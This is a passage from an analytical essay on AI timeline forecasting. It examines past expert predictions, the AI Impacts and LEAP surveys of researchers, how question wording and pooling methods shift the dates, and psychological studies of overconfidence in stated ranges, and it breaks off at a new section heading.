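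Gaps of 50 years between predicted dates were common, but the time between each prediction and its forecast date varied less. Of 62 predictions that the study attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 attributed to non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that both groups tend to say 15 to 25 years, that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, and that readers should dramatically increase their uncertainty about any such date.

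They also tested the suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion that used an edited version of the same data, reports almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

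Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and the waits they predicted were similar to those in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. But a prediction could count as a failure only if its deadline had passed, which excluded many of the long waits. A forecast of "60 years" made in 1965, for example, could not be among the failures. The similarity is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that a 20-year forecast made in 2010 was wrong.

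### The misread column

Four years later, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) undermined the comparison between experts and non-experts. The public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert, but it did label how each forecaster had reached a prediction, using terms such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Somebody had apparently taken the label to mean that the forecaster was an expert, when it described the forecaster's method. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

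"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave an intuition without further justification and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. An expert who built a model therefore went into the other group. Good, Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and had not justified them all in the same way. These repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, but Grace found other doubtful cases. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was among the supposed non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts.

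By then, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had repeated the claim that there was no visible difference between expert and non-expert predictions. Even with correct labels, the sample was too small to establish that. With groups of 62 and 33, a five-point gap between the shares is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 26 in the other.

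After the correction, Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them. Here, "AGI researchers" means people who work specifically on human-level systems, while most AI researchers work on narrower problems.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
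| All groups together | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and people outside the field were the most pessimistic. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* suggests that AGI researchers may have understood the problem better, or that optimists may choose to work on AGI. It says this selection could plausibly move a group's median by a few decades. Armstrong himself called the data incredibly sparse.

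He still saw a clear tendency to say 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", though its strength varied a lot. If the AI researchers who predicted a wait of under 75 years had spread their answers evenly, about 15% of the whole group would have said 10 to 25 years, but 27% did. For AGI researchers, an even spread would have put 18% in that range, but the actual share was 54%. An even spread is a crude standard, since forecasters may have good reasons to think nearer decades more likely than distant ones.

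Clustering would be most suspicious if independent people in different decades had kept predicting that machines would match humans in the same number of years, and the data only partly fit that pattern. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of an edited set of 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who talk to one another, or who answer the same interviewer in the same year, may give similar dates because they share evidence. On the other hand, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports that predictions from before and after 2000 put the date a similar number of years ahead, as one would expect if people pick a convenient distance. Even the median from the 2,778 researchers whom Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed in 2023 was 2047, or 24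 years ahead.

The misread column also produced an unplanned comparison between unexplained expert opinion and predictions with some other basis, and the two sets of dates looked much the same. This would be relevant to whether structured methods change people's forecasts, but the groups are too mixed to show it, since one contains laymen quoting experts and the other contains restatements of older predictions. As Grace observes, Kurzweil gave nearly the same date whether or not he mentioned computing trends, so a date given with a reason wasn't necessarily derived from it.

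### Recent guesses that nobody can score

Recent forecasters differ in how specific their estimates are. Bengio gave a probability for a range of dates, Hinton gave one for a single deadline, and Kokotajlo gave a full probability distribution. Kokotajlo's median date became three years later between 2023 and 2026, although he also changed what he was forecasting. Hassabis gave one range and then another ten months later, without a probability for either.

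The Brier score shows what each of them has at stake, if judges can agree on whether the event has happened:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Score if it happens in that period | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio: 5 to 20 years from August 2023 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Hinton: within 20 years | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kokotajlo: by 2028 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Hassabis: 2 to 3 years from October 2026 | None | Unknown | Unknown |

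Bengio takes the largest risk. Hinton's forecast will get the same score as a coin toss whatever happens, so this one deadline can't show whether he has skill. Hassabis said only that AGI *could* arrive in two to three years. If it has not arrived by October 2029, he would score 0.04 for a 20% chance and 0.81 for a 90% chance. His wording doesn't show which he meant, so an admirer can assume 20% and a critic 90%.

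Good's old ranges have the same defect. The usual rule for scoring a range adds its width in years to a penalty for each year by which the event misses it. The penalty is larger when the forecaster claimed more confidence: 20 points a year for a 90% range and 4 points a year for a 50% range. Good's 1970 range was 20 years wide and ended in 2004. If there is still no ultraintelligent machine in 2026, he has missed by at least 22 years. His score, where lower is better, is at least

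20 + 20 × 22 = 460 if he meant 90%, but 20 + 4 × 22 = 108 if he meant 50%.

Revising a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, but a fair record would count both the old forecast and the new one. Hassabis's two ranges cover most of the period from late 2028 to the end of 2035. If AGI arrives in either range, his supporters can quote the one that contained the date and ignore the other.

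### What insiders know and what they have to gain

The best argument for listening to researchers' guesses is that researchers know things they haven't published and perhaps can't put into words. They see experiments fail, use systems before release and develop a sense of which problems are becoming solvable. Bengio, for example, was working on one of the missing abilities when he shortened his timeline. Armstrong and colleagues are generally critical of expert forecasts, but they accept that judgement "honed by years of related work" may be the best tool available, and they warn outsiders against confidently rejecting it.

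Inside knowledge did not guarantee accurate forecasts in the field's early decades. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy had as much of it as anyone. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that, by all reasonable measures, the Dartmouth organisers' predictions should have been more reliable than those of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field's methods in 1965. Dreyfus's proved more reliable. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report expecting to disagree with it and found its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours in the 1960s, mostly with people like Simon and Minsky, he might have shared their optimism. More than 40 hours, he thought, would probably have brought him closer to Shannon's view.

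Insiders know the most about what is working now, but the date when machines will match humans also depends on problems that nobody has encountered yet. Danny Hillis, who later became a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it in a state of "explosive growth". By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the lab's simple demonstrations had failed to extend to larger problems. Researchers forecasting human-level AI also get almost no feedback on their guesses, and people need feedback to develop reliable intuition.

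Forecasters have reasons to choose a date other than believing it. A date about 20 years away is close enough to attract interest but far enough off that few people will check it during the forecaster's career. Patrick Winston of MIT said in 1982 that when money was scarce, AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Some forecasters, like Hassabis, also want governments to pay attention. Concern for reputation can instead make researchers more cautious. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson thought that colleagues who remembered the early failures held back to look respectable.

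*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports a cursory comparison of surveys with public statements by similar groups of people. The dates predicted in the surveys were 0 to 23 years later. The comparison can't separate exaggeration from the tendency of optimists to speak up more often, but it suggests that the dates people read in the news are earlier than the ones they would get by asking everyone in the field.

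Forecasters' own accounts of their records are a poor substitute for outside scoring. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in one of Kurzweil's books. The predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

The long list of failed guesses is also biased. Until human-level AI arrives, a guess that names a date can only fail or remain open, while a guess of "never" can't be proved wrong. Forecasters with no skill would have produced a list of failures by now, but so would sensible forecasters who gave the early dates a modest chance. The list therefore can't show that today's short timelines are wrong.

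The record of individual guesses is evidence against trusting a narrow range just because of who gave it. Good, Simon and Minsky were eminent and well informed, but their dates were decades too early. If Brockman is right that AGI arrived in September 2026, it came 54 years after Michie's poll, and the most accurate answer was "more than 50 years", which 42% of respondents chose. If he is mistaken, that answer still hasn't been proved wrong, but it sets no upper limit on the wait.

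## Surveys of AI researchers: disagreement, pooling and wording

A survey can collect dates from researchers who would never have published one, which removes some of the bias in the record of public guesses. AI Impacts has run one of the largest series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People who cite a round usually quote one year, such as 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That year summarizes hundreds of answers that differ by decades, and it depends on how the team worded its questions and combined the replies.

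### How the team collects the answers

For the 2023 round, the team looked for everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. It had 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people, or 15%, answered at least one question. The team offered $50 for taking part because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have little reason to volunteer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues estimate in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median respondent spent 16 minutes on the questionnaire.

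Each person saw a random selection of the questions. The team analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. For both events, half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The longest fixed period was 40 years for HLMI but 50 for FAOL. This mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. Because the wording was assigned at random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the wording.

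About 200 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later, which is impossible, so the team discarded those answers.

The dates below come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of 20 such polls that the organisation has kept up to date. The dates for the latest round come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site.

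| Round | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. It analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

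The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team tested the change among respondents who had received fixed probabilities and found it very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiting from more venues in 2023 doesn't seem to explain it either, since researchers from the two conferences in the 2022 round gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else.

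Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. The team asked about 32 tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and the forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average. For 15 of the 18 tasks also included in 2016, the dates had moved later by 2023, although the date for doing every task had moved 14 years earlier. These shifts are logically compatible because HLMI depends on the slowest task, not the typical one. But they suggest that few people reached their HLMI date by thinking through the tasks.

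### Uncertainty and disagreement in the raw answers

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the distribution of the answers as people had typed them. These are the waits, in years from 2023, that respondents gave for HLMI when the team fixed the probabilities:

| Chance of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
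| 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |

The median column shows how uncertain a typical respondent was, with an 80% range of roughly 5 to 50 years. The middle row shows how much respondents disagreed. Even without the earliest 15% and the latest 15% of answers, the even-odds dates ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

The typical respondent's own range is about as wide as the spread between respondents. If both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.90 for the typical range and 0.95 for the spread. When the variance is split as before, disagreement accounts for a little over half of the total, a much smaller share than among Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. Even if all the researchers agreed on their central date, a typical one would still have a range of 45 years.

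About 15% of respondents thought HLMI was at least 90% likely within 15 years, and about 15% thought it would take at least 20 years to become even 10% likely. The two groups' 80% ranges do not overlap, so the outcome will fall outside the ranges of at least one group.

Published charts can hide how much researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues draw a thin band around their pooled curve, and it became thinner between 2022 and 2023. They point out that the band shows how precisely they estimated the *average* view. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise, so a thinner band doesn't mean that researchers' predictions had converged. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

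### From three points to a pooled curve

The gamma curves that the team fitted to each person's three points begin at zero and have a long late tail. Each curve has two parameters, a shape and a scale, and the scale stretches it along the time axis. For someone who gave the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits closely, reaching 10% at 4.9 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 53.

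A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, though, so it can't match every set of three points, and some people's curves fit badly. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance by 150 years but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. The team had picked the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. The error here is only about ten percentage points, but it cuts the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the pooled result hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

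The next step matters far more. For each year, the team took the mean of everyone's probabilities, but it could have taken the median. An invented example with three respondents shows the difference:

| Years from now | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 30% | 5% | 43% | 30% |
| 60 | 100% | 85% | 25% | 70% | 85% |

The optimist pulls the mean above the median at 20 years, and the sceptic pulls it below at 60 years. The median curve therefore starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve, so its range is narrower. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the actual survey answers about HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations.

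When respondents' probabilities are averaged, the sceptics largely determine the late end of the range. If an eighth of respondents give almost no chance by some year, the average cannot reach 90% by then, even if everyone else is certain. This helps explain why the published HLMI curve for 2023 reaches 10% in 2027 but 90% only in 2186.

Averaging the years directly would be worse, because some people answered "never" and the team recorded this as 100 million years. The mean answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was about 457,000 years, roughly what four "never" answers among about 860 people would produce.

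Some forecasters recommend a different average, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean barely falls, to 5.05%, but the geometric result falls to 1.0%. That is appealing if the person who said 0.1% is well informed. In this survey, however, many people's curves were at practically 0% or 100% in almost any given year, and a single answer of 0% makes the pooled result 0%. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers, but the result varied massively with the cap.

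For his own headline he took the median, and he also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he regards them as two wordings of one question. The effect was large:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

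(His recalculation of the FAOL date is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The even-odds date moved 26 years later than the HLMI headline, although nobody changed an answer. The span from 20% to 80% also shrank from 79 years to 55, even though he had added hundreds of people who generally expected a much longer wait. This can happen because the median ignores how far the people on either side are from the middle. His pooled curve is at 80% in 2103, when a quarter of the individual curves are still below 25%.

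Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low". He says he chose the median merely because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or years. He has moderate confidence in combining the two questions. His only "very high" rating is for showing the range of responses next to any pooled curve. For example, the middle half of estimates for 2048 ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

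Whether to use the mean or the median depends on what the reader wants to know. The mean suits someone who has no idea which researcher to trust and wants a forecast that reflects that uncertainty, because it treats each respondent's curve as possibly correct. The median is closer to what the middle of the field thinks. Neither can correct a bias that most respondents share. The combined figure of 2073 is also a forecast of HLMI only if people who were asked about FAOL had the same event in mind.

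### What changes when the wording changes

The pooled curve reaches a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for people given fixed probabilities and after 34 years for people given fixed years, although the event, definition and population were the same. The gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but it does not undermine that shift, because both rounds used both wordings in equal shares. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 37 years the team found in 2022 with the wordings combined.

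The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve-fitting did not create it. The median respondent put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20 when given fixed probabilities, but at 10 and 40 years when given fixed years, so both waits doubled. The effect also appears across the survey's other milestones. For automating the work of retail salespeople, the median answer among people given fixed years was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the people given fixed probabilities gave an earlier date for that chance.

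Nobody has established why the two question formats produce different answers. Asking when the chance will reach 90% may suggest that it will do so fairly soon, and asking for the chance within 10 years may encourage a cautiously low number. People were also responding to the event itself, which counts against the cruder explanation that they entered a standard low, middle and high percentage whatever the question. The median answers were 0%, 2% and 10% for FAOL, compared with 10%, 30% and 50% for HLMI, although two of the three periods were identical.

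The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 in the latest round, and it is harder to justify. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. FAOL even sounds slightly easier to meet, because it requires only that people *could* build the machines. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they mention two features of the questionnaire that might.

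Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption should make HLMI dates earlier, but it probably explains only a small part of the gap between HLMI and FAOL dates. In 2051, the FAOL curve reaches 20%, while the HLMI curve is already slightly above 50%. For the assumption to explain all of that difference, respondents would have to think there was about a 60% chance of a disruption severe enough to delay HLMI beyond 2051.

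The order of the questions is a better candidate. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The HLMI group was not asked these questions first. Thinking of one job that is especially hard to automate could easily push a date back by decades. If this is the reason for the gap, the FAOL answers may be the more carefully considered ones, because HLMI also requires machines to do the hardest task, and people may not have thought of it. It is equally possible that focusing on one hard case leads people to give dates that are too late. The team could test whether the earlier questions cause the gap by also giving them to the HLMI group, but the published rounds always presented the list of jobs together with the word "occupation", so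 their effects cannot be separated.

In a third question, the survey team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they joined it, rather than asking for a date. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 years to human level, which is close to the direct HLMI answer and far from the FAOL one. But this figure is for a typical area, and both HLMI and FAOL depend on the slowest area. The method can also give very different results. Starting around 2012, Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts a similar question, and most said that their subfield had covered no more than 10% of the distance in 20 years, which implies a wait of roughly two centuries.

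The choice of wording affects what the public hears. Of 20 academic articles citing the 2023 results, Adamczewski found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Someone reading those six would think that researchers expect full automation around mid-century, unaware that a randomly chosen group of the same researchers put something very similar in the next century.

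### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT tournament, puts successive rounds of questions to a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whereas AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each round. LEAP includes AI experts and superforecasters, and the institute also questions members of the public for comparison.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

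Those years look close to the HLMI dates, but they are conditional on success before 2100. Without the condition, the experts' figures imply roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050, so their overall even-odds date is later than that. The latest AI Impacts round reached 50% in 2042 for HLMI, which covers physical work as well and ought to be harder. The people and the questions both differ, and a majority of panellists might take years to recognise AGI after it arrives. Still, a reader who put 2042 and 2050 side by side would think the two groups agreed more than they do.

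LEAP's wording has also been disputed. In 2025 the institute gave panellists several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked them to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. In the "rapid" scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that nobody had asked for that probability and that there was no obvious way to work it out from the answers.

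The objection is sound. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every colleague will choose "rapid", and that otherwise none will. Another is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of colleagues to exaggerate it and choose "rapid". Both would answer 23%, though the second gives rapid progress no chance. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question is less vulnerable because it did ask for a probability, but the event in question is a majority opinion, just as the XPT's event was the opinion of Nick Bostrom.

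Experts on a standing panel still disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 LEAP question on whether AI will solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% likelihood and another quarter only 30%. The question was narrow, with a clear test and a fixed deadline, so vague definitions can't fully explain why experts disagree about AGI.

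Panellists' answers to related questions also do not always fit together. In the 2026 round, the institute asked about the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened in April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the record would pass 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert's date for 8 hours was 2030. The superforecasters expected almost the same figure for the end of 2026 but gave 2028 for 8 hours, which is closer to that pace. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may have formed a separate impression for each question.

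### Who does not answer

The response rate was 15%, and the other 85% could hold almost any view, so the responses alone are not enough to establish what the whole field thinks. To check whether respondents were typical, the AI Impacts team looked up public information on 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied, and women were 66% as common, though women made up only about a tenth of the field. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate.

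An imbalance in who responded matters only if the missing people hold different opinions. Most of the characteristics the team checked had no clear link with HLMI dates, but region did. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they were 84% as likely as average to respond. Correcting for this would raise their share of the respondents who gave an HLMI date and a region from 39% to about 46%. Given the 11-year gap, that increase would change the average by less than one year, far less than the 17-year effect of wording.

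Enthusiasts and alarmists are unlikely to have driven the survey results, although a common suspicion is that people worried about AI are keener to take part. Grace's *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods, reports that only 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive. These figures also show that most of the forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely, and they answered it in a few minutes.

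The survey has a more serious gap in its coverage of staff at the leading AI laboratories. The team finds people through their publications at six venues, and those companies now publish less there, so many of their researchers never get an invitation. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think this group is probably under-represented in the latest round. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect the problem, because everyone in both groups was invited.

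In 2025 Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities about AI that automates AI research. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers. If laboratory staff in general expect faster progress, including them in surveys would bring the pooled dates forward, but interviews with 25 selected people are not enough to estimate by how much.

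Earlier polls show how much the choice of participants can matter. According to AI Impacts, surveys between 2009 and 2013 found median dates for human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, and many of the participants came from AGI conferences. Polls from 2016 to 2022 drew mainly on mainstream researchers, and most gave dates close to 2060. The dates moved later because the organisers had started asking different people, often with stricter definitions, not because bad news had made the field more pessimistic.

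Outsiders' forecasts are also sometimes earlier than experts' and sometimes later. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, the median non-expert expected human-level AI in 2039, 22 years earlier than the median AI expert did. In the 2026 LEAP round, the public's date for 8-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

### Opinion and accuracy

Surveys give good evidence of what researchers believe. The AI Impacts rounds show that the field has no consensus on when HLMI will arrive, that forecasts moved sharply earlier after 2022, and that a substantial minority take seriously the possibility that it will arrive within a decade. It is therefore wrong to say either that "the experts" expect AGI by 2030 or that no serious researcher does.

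It is harder to say whether the pooled date is reliable. Grace and colleagues note that when answers differ this much, few can be close to the truth, but the average of many poor guesses can still be good. Averaging works when people's errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then cancel. In the wording experiments, however, changing the form of the question shifted hundreds of people's answers in the same direction. Such errors don't cancel, so a larger sample would measure the 17-year and 34-year answers more precisely without bringing them closer together.

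*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that researchers also have no track record on this question that could be used to correct their answers. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about AI, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a reasonable argument for surveying researchers, but it is not evidence that HLMI will arrive in 2042 or 2047.

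## Tests of intuitive and structured judgement in other fields

Nobody can yet score researchers' dates for HLMI, but psychologists have spent decades scoring the same kinds of judgement on questions with known answers. They have asked people to put ranges around numbers they could not look up, compared experts with novices, and randomly assigned forecasters to different procedures. Structured methods often beat unaided judgement in these tests, although in some the extra structure made the answers worse.

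### How often stated ranges contain the truth

In the usual experiment, a psychologist asks people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence* reports that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, looked for the cause of overconfidence by asking people questions such as when the first hot-air balloon flight took place. Inconsistency in the width of people's ranges could alone explain some of the misses. Suppose a person's 80% ranges have the right width on average, but half are 50% too wide and half are 50% too narrow. If her errors follow a bell curve, the wide ranges will contain the truth 95% of the time and the narrow ones 48%, so overall her ranges will contain it 71% of the time.

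Soll and Klayman found that such variation can cause overconfidence, but the main cause was that people's ranges were too narrow for how much they knew. Some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow contains the truth only 39% of the time. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two answers, so producing a range seems an especially error-prone way to express uncertainty.

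The way a range is requested also affects overconfidence. An experimenter can ask for a single 80% range, or ask separately for a low number that the person is 90% sure is below the truth and a high number that the person is 90% sure is above it. The two requests mean the same thing, but *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) recounts that Soll and Klayman found more overconfidence in the single ranges. In one such comparison, single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and separate bounds 57%, both well short of 80%. Soll and Klayman suggest that people who consider each end separately search their memory twice and find more varied evidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the benefit of asking separately as slight.

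People seem to be less overconfident when they judge a range than when they invent one. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, had participants produce ranges and also estimate the probability that the same ranges contained the answer. Overconfidence almost disappeared when they estimated probabilities. For a dissertation, Haran developed a related method in which the experimenter divides all the possible values into intervals and the person gives a probability for each one. This reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. In a study of experts quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*, participants gave a realistic low, high and best guess, then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time.

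According to these results, Bengio's "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence" uses the least reliable format, a single range at a confidence level chosen in advance. The AI Impacts respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years had a task more like judging a range than producing one, so their answers should be more spread out than those of the other half. But in both groups, the median wait for a 50% chance was four times the median wait for a 10% chance.

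### What experts do better

AI researchers know far more about AI than students know about the Nile, so their ranges might be right more often. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) tested whether expertise has this effect, using 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 20 facts about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half of the questions and novice on the other. This made it unlikely that differences in age or education would be mistaken for effects of expertise.

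Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of Americans who used online banking. On these, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts centred their ranges closer to the truth but also made them narrower, and the effects on their hit rate roughly cancelled. If the errors follow a bell curve, experts' ranges needed to be about 2.8 times as wide to contain the truth 90% of the time, and novices' about 3.1 times.

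On questions about quantities, such as IBM's revenue, experts did somewhat better than students, with 43% against 36%. Their ranges were again better centred but this time no narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect the difference arose because the IT answers averaged more than 27 billion and the students could not make their ranges wide enough for such large numbers.

Another 136 students then looked at the percentage questions and predicted the results. They correctly expected experts to give narrower and better-placed ranges, but wrongly expected those ranges to contain the true answer 75% of the time. Their guess for novices, 48%, was nearly correct. They made the same mistake when predicting how people like themselves would do on questions about their own university.

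These were questions about facts, and neither group made such estimates for a living. But McKenzie and colleagues also review studies of people working in their own fields. Professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% ranges that were right 40% to 60% of the time. In a study of exchange rates one day and one week ahead, experts made better point predictions than well-informed amateurs, but both groups' 90% ranges were right only 40% to 56% of the time. Auditors did much better, giving 98% ranges for account balances that were right 93% of the time. However, the experimenters had given them detailed training in probability, so their accuracy may not have come from their professional experience.

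People may give narrow ranges because listeners want them. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster treat an estimate as a message in which the speaker balances accuracy against informativeness. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a house that sells for $525,000. Many buyers would probably find an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 more useful than one of $200,000 to $800,000, although only the wider range includes the price. Listeners can see at once how informative a range is, but may take years to find out whether it was correct. An AI researcher who says "5 to 20 years" instead of "2 to 200" therefore avoids disappointing the audience immediately, and may never be held to account if the narrower range is wrong.

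### Ranges of decades that are still too narrow

The typical respondent to the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave an 80% range of roughly 5 to 50 years for the arrival of HLMI. Even this range could be too narrow, because what matters is its width compared with the forecaster's usual errors, and those could be enormous when the event is unprecedented.

If such a respondent, whose median is 20 years, is as overprecise as the people whose ranges were 40% of the proper width, the range should be 2.5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. The low end would move from 5 years to about 8 months, and the high end from 50 years to about 200. If the respondent is only as overprecise as people who stated their bounds separately and were right 57% of the time, the corrected range is about 2 to 90 years. These calculations use a correction from general-knowledge questions, so they are unsuitable as forecasts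 of HLMI, but they show that a 45-year range can still be too narrow.

The survey answers give some reason to suspect this. We can model each respondent's range and the spread between respondents as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with the standard deviations of 0.90 and 0.95 found earlier, and assume that everyone's range has the typical width. The respondents do best if HLMI arrives in 2043, when about 78% of their 80% ranges would contain the date. The share falls to 58% if it arrives in 2073 and to 31% if it arrives in 2123. As a group, they would do about as well as they claimed only if the date fell very close to their own median.

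Some individuals may instead be underconfident, giving ranges that are too wide. The auditors, for example, were underconfident in their 50% and 80% ranges, though their 98% ranges were slightly too narrow. A researcher with good private evidence about the next few years could also give an unnecessarily wide range, out of caution or because colleagues disagree.

### Breaking an estimate into parts

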